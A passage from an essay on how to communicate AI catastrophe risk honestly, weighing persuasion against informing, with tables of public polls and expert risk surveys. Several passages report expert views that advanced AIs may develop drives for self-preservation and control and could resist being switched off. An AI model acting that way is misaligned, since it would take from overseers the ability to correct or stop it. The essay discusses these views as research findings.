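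Others would rather improve the tests that reveal dangerous abilities. ControlAI objects in *Designing the DIP* that this leaves the hardest part of the problem to somebody else, because a company could ignore an alarming result and carry on. That is a fair criticism of a plan that only involves testing. But ControlAI's plan also relies on other people, as it needs governments to pass bans and then enforce an international agreement.

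The public is no more united. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 28% of registered voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that in a survey the following May, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently.

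Campaigners could reply that they agree governments should prepare to slow AI development. MIRI's off-switch and the request in "Pacing the Frontier" would both help governments prepare, and some of ControlAI's licensing rules might too. A doctor can likewise tell a patient with chest pain to go to hospital before anyone knows which treatment is best. The reply is a fairly good argument for urging governments to prepare, but a much weaker one for telling voters that only a halt will be enough. Even the case for preparing lacks the kind of evidence that supports cervical screening.

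### Whether people need persuading

Polls suggest that Americans already favour caution. In August 2023, a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

Several organisations have polled Americans more recently. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) both report a survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) give further results from September 2026. The table also includes the Fox News survey from May.

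| Source | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Labow | Should the US government prioritise keeping AI under human control? | About 80% yes |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Do people support independent safety standards for AI companies? | 86% support them |
| CBS News | How fast should AI development go? | Most favour slowing down, very few want to stop completely |
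| Fox News | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely urgent, 37% very urgent |
| Fox News | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% the public, 19% innovation |

(The questions are paraphrased, apart from the words in quotation marks.)

These results don't show how much delay or expense people would accept. Someone can think AI is developing "too fast" without wanting a law to slow it down. The alternatives that pollsters offer also affect the answers. In the December 2025 Fox News survey, 80% chose careful development to manage risks, and 20% chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. But most people in the CBS News survey thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, so many Americans apparently want both to slow down and to stay ahead.

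Campaigners have little need to persuade the public that independent safety standards are a good idea, but they do need to persuade it to support a complete halt, because very few people want one. People who fear AI catastrophe also disagree more about a halt than about any other policy, so campaigners for a halt have the weakest grounds for claiming to know the best action, even though they have the greatest need to persuade.

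Campaigners may reply that politicians can safely ignore support that people express only to pollsters. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, the originator of ControlAI's plan instead attributes politicians' inaction to most of the lawmakers ControlAI meets not having heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction from it. He divides the work into getting attention, giving information, persuading and prompting action, and calls persuasion "literally the easiest step". ControlAI mostly skips it, he says, because people already care about staying alive when they learn that they might die. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign.

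If he is right, informing people can build support, and the argument for persuasion loses its third premise. Some commenters on the essay doubted that the signatures show this. One counted 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, about 5% of the chamber. He looked up five of them and found only one who had spoken publicly about the dangers of superintelligence. Another argued that information may be enough to get someone to sign a vague statement, but that passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires persuasion.

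Lawmakers who agree to a briefing may also already be unusually sympathetic. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians with that of eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote. Comparing recruitment is a sensible way to judge a campaign that wants supporters, but only a test of what lawmakers understood could show whether ControlAI's information won them over.

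Public opinion on climate change gives some support to people who doubt that information is enough. Moser and Dilling describe how public concern fell towards the end of the 2000s while evidence of accelerating impacts accumulated. At the end of 2009, concern reached new lows in surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. A severe economic downturn had given people other things to worry about, and scientists can publish a lot without much of it reaching voters. Evidence alone may not raise concern, but the decline doesn't show that good informative messages fail.

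### What persuasion can achieve

If information builds support too slowly, persuasion might not be any quicker. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of "The 2024 State of the Climate Report"* describes two studies in which climate messages barely changed attitudes or intentions, whatever form the messages took. Language that emphasised what people could do had modest effects among Democrats but little effect overall.

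Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics* reports similarly weak results for framing, or presenting the same issue in a different light. In one study, describing climate action as good for health or the economy did not change attitudes. Analyses combining dozens of health studies found that it made little or no difference whether messages emphasised what people gain by protecting themselves or what they lose by not doing so.

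When persuasion does work, its effect may not last. After Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 letter on the environment, the share of American adults who saw climate change as a moral issue rose by 6 percentage points, then fell back over the following year (Maibach, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2022, *Harnessing the power of communication and behavior science to enhance society's response*). Maibach and colleagues think the share probably fell because people stopped hearing the message in the news and in church.

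They recommend simple, clear messages that many trusted people repeat often. They cite an analysis of 14 online advertising campaigns in which the best frequency was around 80 exposures a month. A campaign would need a lot of money to show voters a message that often, and an AI company could probably afford to show them its own message even more often.

### What persuasion can cost

People may lose trust in communicators who persuade them. The experiments described earlier usually found small losses, but they involved one or two messages from strangers, and a real organisation can lose more trust than that. During a 1976 referendum campaign on nuclear power in California, the San Francisco office of the federal Energy Research and Development Administration distributed 78,000 pamphlets defending the industry's safety. According to the National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication*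 (1989), members of Congress were outraged, and the agency's evasive response to criticism damaged its credibility.

A concealed motive can be a problem even among allies. One critic of the ControlAI essay accused the organisation of exaggerating the harm from deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in an earlier campaign, and suspected that its real aim was to slow AI down. The essay's author denied that the campaign was misleading. Outsiders can't know what he intended, but ControlAI would not have invited that suspicion if it had openly given AI catastrophe as its reason for the campaign.

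Persuasion may also leave people feeling helpless. *Evolution of the Knowledge Mapping of Climate Change Communication Research* cites a study in which catastrophic images of climate change attracted attention but didn't make people feel personally involved. A truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll feared losing his job, mentioned the film *The Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Helplessness isn't inevitable, since the fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed didn't backfire on average. ControlAI rejects fatalism and asks people to contact their lawmakers.

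A campaign could turn AI into a partisan issue. About three-quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, but few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling it. In the Fox News survey from May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of innovation. The parties differed much more on foreign policy: 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting alone. The halt MIRI proposes requires an international agreement, so it risks dividing the parties more than domestic safety standards would.

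Finally, talk of extremely powerful AI could encourage governments to build it, because officials who hear that superhuman AI might soon be possible may decide that their own country must have it first. President Trump already opposes slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. MIRI argues that nobody could win such a race, because superhuman AI would kill everyone no matter who built it. That argument should deter officials who accept all of it, but those who believe only that the technology will be powerful have a reason to hurry.

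Purely informative messages could also encourage a race, because an accurate account of AI risk has to explain what the systems might be able to do. This danger is therefore a reason for care in any communication about advanced AI, and a weaker objection to persuasion in particular. The effect would be hard to measure, because governments also have commercial and military reasons to race.

### The case for informing people even when the matter is urgent

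Many people who work on climate change find it frustrating to only inform the public. In an email published by Discover, the risk consultant David Ropeik wrote that giving people information so they can make up their own minds sounds moral and democratic, but is less than campaigners want. He also warned that messages that feel manipulative usually fail.

Fischhoff defended informing people in a 2007 paper on climate change, "Nonpersuasive Communication about Matters of Greatest Urgency". The title rejects the idea that urgency alone justifies persuasion. Informing people well takes considerable work. Maibach and colleagues credit Fischhoff with proposing in 2007 that scientists form communication teams. In their version, a subject expert checks the facts, a social scientist studies how people understand them, and a communication specialist works out how to reach the audience.

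Fischhoff cared about what happened to the climate, calling it a major gamble in *Climate Talk* and writing that "Reasonable people act when faced with catastrophic threats." Someone with that belief can inform people and still expect many of them to support action. If they don't, the communicator has to consider whether the message failed to explain the danger or the audience had good reasons to disagree.

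Respect for people's autonomy supports this approach. People have their own views on how much risk to accept for the sake of new medicines, cheaper goods or more interesting work, and a campaigner who picks only the facts that favour a halt makes part of that judgement for them. People who are certain they are right can also go beyond persuasion. Brewer reports that many doctors feel so strongly about cervical screening that they withhold birth control pills until women have had their annual test.

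Communicators can also be wrong. ControlAI notes that Yudkowsky's early plan for dealing with superintelligence kept the subject within a small elite, but that he changed his mind and now emphasises public awareness. If he had persuaded everyone to follow the early plan, they would have had to reverse course with him. A rule that allows one-sided persuasion whenever communicators feel sure would also have allowed it for the nuclear industry in the 1970s, whose promoters felt sure too.

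An informed audience can help communicators discover their mistakes, but only if the communicators are willing to learn from disagreement. MIRI writes that policymakers will pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they come to understand that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone. On that view, a minister who has read all the evidence and opposes a halt has not understood. MIRI does try to guard against error by talking to very technical audiences, who it hopes will hold it to a high standard.

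Advocates have three main replies. One is that silence favours the status quo. In *Designing the DIP*, ControlAI argues that people who knew about the risk of extinction played it down in public for over a decade, which eroded trust and kept society from dealing with the problem. This is a strong argument against silence but a weaker one against Fischhoff, because a communicator who explains the risk fully and leaves the decision to the audience isn't silent. MIRI similarly describes its approach as "simply telling the truth as we know it", which is compatible with informing people as long as the truth includes the case against a halt.

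Another reply is that industry also persuades people. Brewer describes how cigarette companies advertised a deadly product as slimming, cool and sexy, and how the FDA responded with warning labels whose equally striking images showed smoking as ugly and lethal. AI companies have also tried to influence governments. Vox reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI rules while publicly calling for regulation. If only the companies argued their case, legislators would hear only one side. That justifies having advocates for the other side, but it doesn't justify misleading anyone. The FDA also had far better evidence about cigarettes than anyone has about superhuman AI.

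Advocates can also argue that autonomy is worth little if people die, and that an uninformed public that chose badly might never be able to correct its mistake. But campaigners can explain this, and most voters can understand why irreversible harm deserves extra weight. The argument for persuasion is stronger if an informed public understands this and still refuses to act. However, persuasion would then have to replace a considered judgement, and campaigners would need a very good reason to think their own was better.

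### From patient to voter

Fischhoff's materiality standard comes from medicine, where patients decide what happens to their own bodies, but voters also decide what happens to other people. If a majority votes for a bad AI law, the law also harms people who voted against it, and children and foreigners, who had no vote.

This makes open persuasion easier to defend. A doctor who pressures a patient interferes in a decision that belongs to the patient, but a campaigner who argues with a voter has to live with the result too. The National Research Council points out that people in public debates expect arguments to reflect the interests and politics of whoever makes them. Patients usually expect a doctor's advice to be more impartial.

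But misleading a voter is in one way worse than misleading a patient, because people who never saw the message suffer the consequences. The material facts also have to include effects on other people. A voter who cares only about their own job might not change their choice on learning how an AI law would affect poorer countries, but people in those countries would consider that information highly relevant. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin still apply the idea of an informed decision to support for climate policies, and it can work for AI policies if communicators include these wider effects.

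Not every voter needs as much information as a patient. The National Research Council holds that communication about a personal choice succeeds only if it adequately informs the person choosing. In public debate, the council doesn't expect every citizen to understand every regulatory decision. Citizens need to be confident that someone who shares their interests and values is well informed and represents them competently. A nurse who knows little about AI could rely on a trade union that has studied it, provided the union has heard more than one side.

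The Council sets a more demanding standard for an official who makes the decision. The official is adequately informed only when no other available information would justify changing the choice. A minister considering a halt would therefore need to know the evidence on AI risk, the likely downsides of a halt, and whether other countries would comply. A campaign that gave the minister only the alarming evidence would fall well short of this standard, even if the same material would be an ordinary contribution to an election.

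### Separate informers and advocates

One compromise is for some organisations to inform people and others to advocate openly. The National Research Council supports a version of this. It holds government officials to a stricter standard than advocacy groups, companies or private citizens, because officials hold a public trust and spend public money. The council's committee agreed that it is always appropriate to inform people and never appropriate to deceive them, but couldn't agree on explicit guidelines for everything in between.

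The Council says officials may persuade only if a legitimate public process authorises it, as when Congress wrote the warnings for cigarette packets. It also discusses officials who learned that chlorofluorocarbons threatened the ozone layer and urged the highest levels of government to support a treaty limiting the chemicals. An AI safety official with strong evidence of an approaching danger could reasonably do the same. Sending voters one-sided leaflets during a referendum on AI would be much harder to defend.

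For AI, Bengio and colleagues could continue to assess the evidence without recommending policies, while MIRI campaigned for a halt and companies argued against it. ControlAI would have to be clearer about its role, because it wants to equip people "to take their own stance on the issue" but also tells supporters to inform everyone in the democratic process and "convince them to take a stance on these policies". If it counts a well-briefed lawmaker who opposes a ban as a failure, it is an advocate and should introduce itself to lawmakers as one.

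The informing body would need safeguards against its own bias. The National Research Council selects committee members with a range of perspectives and sends their reports to independent reviewers. A panel on AI chosen in the same way could publish the points on which its members still disagree. It would also need money to reach the public, who would otherwise hear mainly from advocates while only specialists read its balanced reports.

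Competing advocates can help inform an audience. The Council observes that judges, elected officials and interested citizens often learn from biased messages by comparing several. This works only for people who hear both sides and know that each is trying to influence them. A voter who sees 80 advertisements a month from one side and none from the other would learn much less, so advocates should still include the facts that would change people's choices.

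In *Climate Talk*, Fischhoff calls for natural scientists, social scientists and activists to collaborate, and asks activists to test their messages instead of trusting their hunches. An AI campaign could ask an independent panel to check its facts and still decide for itself what to recommend. The panel would have to be free to publish its corrections, including ones that made the campaign's case less persuasive.

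## What communicators can claim about the risk and about their audience

An independent panel can correct a campaign's facts, but the campaign still has to decide how strongly to state them. Even without writing anything false, it can exaggerate its claims about the danger, such as how likely experts think human extinction is, and about its audience, such as how many people a talk has worried.

An organization that wants to inform people should tell them how widely experts disagree about AI catastrophe and why, even if this makes people trust it somewhat less. An advocate can argue for one view, but should make clear that some experts disagree.

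### How far experts disagree

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its latest results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives estimates from a panel of AI experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

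| Source | Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | AI researchers, December 2024 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, 10% if it is rapid |
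| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, late 2025 | Chance by 2030 of a catastrophic outcome, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, from each of 24 risks | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

Every row includes 10%, but the figure means something different each time. AI Impacts set no time limit in its general question, which also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. The forecasting panel's 10% covers only deaths and applies only if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. If AI is still just a capable assistant by then, the estimate falls to 2%.

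The Delphi experts set a much lower threshold for catastrophe, which a $100 billion loss could meet even if nobody died. A campaigner could quote their "more than 10% within five years" and let readers assume it refers to mass death. But the forecasting panel's median estimate for a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity (more than 800 million people) by 2030 was only 1% with rapid progress and 0.08% with slow progress.

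If the surveys are right, researchers are more worried than they used to be. The median answer to AI Impacts' general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

Reporting this as "half of AI researchers" would be risky, because the 51% amounts to about 760 people, or 4% of those invited, and nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried researchers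 are. But it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to, and some of those researchers are very worried.

To guard against the effects of wording, AI Impacts randomly gives people one of three versions of the question, one of which asks about the next hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, all three versions produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. But it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because someone who rejects the whole survey never sees any version.

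To show the range of expert estimates, the shares of experts above 10% and above 25% are much more useful than quotes from famous individuals, and they fit in one sentence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. A reader who sees only these two figures learns that experts disagree but not how many give estimates near either extreme.

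### Why they disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, because one person's estimate covers only extinction and another's includes any permanent loss of human power. People also make different assumptions about how quickly AI will improve, how hard it will be to make it safe, and how governments and companies will respond. Two experts could agree about the technology but give very different estimates because only one trusts governments to step in.

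They also disagree about whether future AIs will have goals of their own. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and about 10% replied. He asked the 111 participants how far they agreed with nine statements. Among the participants, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. But 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

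People who expected AI to remain a tool were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and those who expected it to protect itself were more likely to want researchers to be concerned. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an AI system could come to resist being switched off, a question that communicators can explain to the public.

Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Only 15% of people who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways for humans to supervise systems more capable than themselves) thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. He also writes that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

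Unfamiliarity may explain scepticism, but worry may also lead people to read more about AI safety. Field's own experiment gives some reason to doubt the first explanation. He randomly assigned participants to read either a warning about technology or AI, or a magazine article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor existential risk. Their views barely changed, and he found no significant differences between the texts. However, only 87 people got past this stage, so he could have missed a small effect, and reading a short passage isn't equivalent to years of reading.

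Someone could easily mislead people by quoting only one of this survey's findings. A campaigner could report that 78% of experts think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while an AI company could report that 43% think those risks are overstated. Both figures are correct, and at least a fifth of the participants must have agreed with both statements. An informative account would give both figures, because someone can believe that a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to take it seriously.

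### Making a strong sentence accurate

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him saying that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that they think this could happen by the end of the decade.

The phrase "the people building AI" overstates how many of them hold this belief, since it suggests all of them, or at least most. The word "could" is also too vague about the danger, because it fits even a one-in-a-million chance. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, was more precise when he estimated a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade.

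An advocate could therefore write:

> Some people building AI think it could kill us all, and one of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, puts the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

The new sentence is still alarming, but it is harder to dismiss because it contains a name, a number and a period that readers can check. The newspaper's own summary turns one person's estimate for ten years into several people's estimate for about four years. It says that safety researchers at Anthropic estimate a chance of more than 10% "this decade".

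A leaflet meant to inform voters would need more than Hubinger's opinion. It could say:

AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In a December 2024 survey, about half of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Only one in ten of those invited replied. Researchers who expect AI to remain a tool tend to worry less than those who expect it to resist being switched off.

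This version is three sentences longer than the advocate's, but readers learn how common the fear is and what would have to be true to justify it. They still need to know whether a proposed law would help.

An advocate with a much higher estimate than most researchers can be equally open about the difference. Someone who believes the chance is above 90% could add that about three-quarters of the researchers who answered the survey put it below 25%, then explain their reasons for disagreeing. This gives the reader a reason to keep reading, and opponents can't accuse the advocate of hiding the disagreement.

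Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, interviewed 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies on video. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes the interviews, including one in which Geoffrey Irving compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that the 12 aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. But Palisade says this in a list of answers to common questions, which someone who sees only a clip of Irving will probably never read. A line of text on the video itself would reach many more people.

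### Three results about audiences

Campaigners often cite surveys to show that the public is aware of AI risk or that a message has worked. The result from the Harvard event with Nate Soares, for example, would be easy to overstate. The median risk estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, but only 29 of the 89 people whose answers could be matched gave a higher estimate afterwards, and six gave a lower one.

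Kestin and Soares conclude that an event like this talk can meaningfully change how people see the risk, particularly newcomers. But the 89 respondents were only about half of the roughly 180 attendees, and all of them had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. The audience was therefore unusual even for Harvard, although opinion may have shifted since those surveys.

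The claim about newcomers has a further weakness. The organisers waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known about the subject beforehand, and it would have been better to ask before it began. Someone who learned a lot during the hour might look back and decide that they had known very little, and would also be likely to have changed their estimate. This could make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

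About a third of the people who answered the survey both times gave a higher estimate after the talk than before it. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the talk caused the increase. It also can't show how a talk would affect people who would never attend one.

Wilson's pilot study was also too small to support his claims about it. He had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk, which took about three minutes on average, and then asked how the reading had affected their concern. 79% said they had become more concerned. Twenty of the 100 were his friends and family, who may have known what he hoped to hear.

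He didn't measure anyone's concern before they read the text, and had no comparison group that read an unrelated text. The 79% is the share of people who thought they had changed, not necessarily the share who did. Field asked his experts to rate the same statements before and after reading, and their ratings changed little. Experts are probably harder to influence than the general public, but the two results show that asking people whether they changed can produce a very different result from measuring the change.

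Wilson writes that his results "confirm" that influencing public perceptions of AI risk is highly tractable, and cites an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228. Here, *f* measures how much average scores differed between the readers of the four texts, relative to how much scores varied among readers of the same text. If all four texts had made everyone equally and extremely worried, *f* would have been zero. The differences between the texts also weren't statistically significant.

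The results also can't show whether the readers were better informed. One of the texts told them that surveys generally find more concern about catastrophic risks among people who know more about AI. But Field found that worried experts knew more about AI safety and slightly less about practical machine learning. Some of Wilson's readers may have become more concerned partly because they believed this oversimplified claim. He can accurately write that most of the 100 people who read his texts said they felt more concerned, which is a reasonable basis for a larger trial with a comparison group.

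The last example, the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, makes a claim about the whole country in its title. The organisation, which tries to increase public awareness of existential risks, asked 300 American adults to list three events "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", ranked from most to least probable. It counted people as aware if they included AI or something similar, such as robots or computers.

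This is a sensible way to find out whether AI comes to mind without a prompt, but it doesn't quite measure awareness. Someone who has read several books on AI risk but considers nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid more likely would count as unaware, while someone who wrote "robots" after watching a film would count as aware. The question also doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, because they have to list three causes even if they consider all of them nearly impossible.

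People give very different answers when a poll names the danger than when the question is open-ended. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in a September poll saw a moderate risk. Researchers' answers also vary in this way. Only 3% of the more than 4,000 researchers in one survey named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely, while half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put its probability at 10% or more. These figures are compatible, since people can take a danger seriously without thinking of it first.

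The Observatory's trend is more informative than its latest figure. The Observatory found 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. With random samples of 300, chance alone could easily make any one figure wrong by 4 or 5 points, but it would rarely produce a rise from 24% to 34%. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, so they may follow technology news more closely than most Americans. That matters less for the trend, provided the website's users haven't changed much.

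To its credit, the Observatory writes that the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself and that some participants didn't take the questions seriously. It should have chosen an equally careful title. "More Americans now name AI as a likely cause of extinction" would have been nearly as striking and much closer to its findings.

### What an informed public would support

Campaigners sometimes go further and claim that the public would support their policy if it understood the issue. An ordinary poll can't show this, because it records what people think now, and many of them may never have considered what the policy would involve. Suppose 70 out of 100 people support a pause in AI development. After learning about the dangers of AI and the medical research a pause might delay, 30 supporters might turn against it and 10 opponents might start to support it, leaving 50 in favour. It's also possible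 that nobody would change their mind, and we can't tell from the original poll which would happen.

Experts don't agree on a policy either, so communicators can't use them as a substitute for an informed public. When AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%, which is still small.

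Experts also differ from the public in more than knowledge. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Experts may be optimistic partly because they chose to work on AI and earn their living from it. Yet the public seems to expect fewer disasters than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Someone who came to share the experts' views might therefore expect both more accidents and more benefits from AI, so it is hard to guess what they would want the government to do.

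Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are a better test of what an informed public would support. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then ask the same survey questions again. A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members, who meet for longer and write recommendations. If support for a policy is high at the end, and members understand the arguments against it, the organisers have some evidence that an informed public would support it. They also need to survey a similar group that doesn't deliberate, because news such as the Hugging Face hack could change everyone's views in the meantime.

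*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of deliberation in which AI replaced the other citizens. Each of 746 people divided a budget among four priorities in an area of AI safety. They did this in three ways: by joining a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public, by having an AI agent interview them and speak on their behalf, and by giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. Participants changed their views significantly in all three versions. The changes were largest when they joined the discussion themselves, which most participants also preferred.

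This is evidence that discussion can change what people want from AI policy, so a poll taken beforehand may be a poor guide to what they would support after thinking about it. It is weak evidence about which policies an informed public would choose. The participants had to spend the whole budget on the priorities they were given, so they couldn't choose to spend any of it on something else, such as hospitals. They also heard from AI agents playing invented people, whose arguments may differ from those of real neighbours. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems and has an interest in how they are regulated.

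People can also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that an AI agent had more influence on the final budget when it spoke later, or when it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. In human discussions, a few confident people can have a similar influence if they do most of the talking. Organisers should therefore test what members have learned as well as record what they now support.

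A campaign that can't afford an assembly could run a trial like the Australian one on breast screening, in which the better-informed women were less keen to be screened. A campaign for an AI law should be prepared to find that informing people may likewise lower their support. Until it has run such a trial, it can report how many people support the law and the question they answered, and leave out any claim about what they would think if they knew more.

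| Claim | Evidence it needs | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| People are aware of the risk | A representative sample, asked whether they have heard of it | The share who list AI among three causes of extinction |
| A message made people more worried | The same question about concern, put to randomly chosen readers and non-readers | Readers saying that the message worried them |
| A message left people better informed | The same comparison, with a test of material facts that includes false claims | Readers feeling more confident |
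| The public supports a policy | A representative sample, asked about that specific policy, with the wording published | Support among people who came to a talk |
| The public would support it if informed | A representative sample, some of whom randomly receive balanced information, with tests of both knowledge and support | An ordinary poll, or the opinions of experts |
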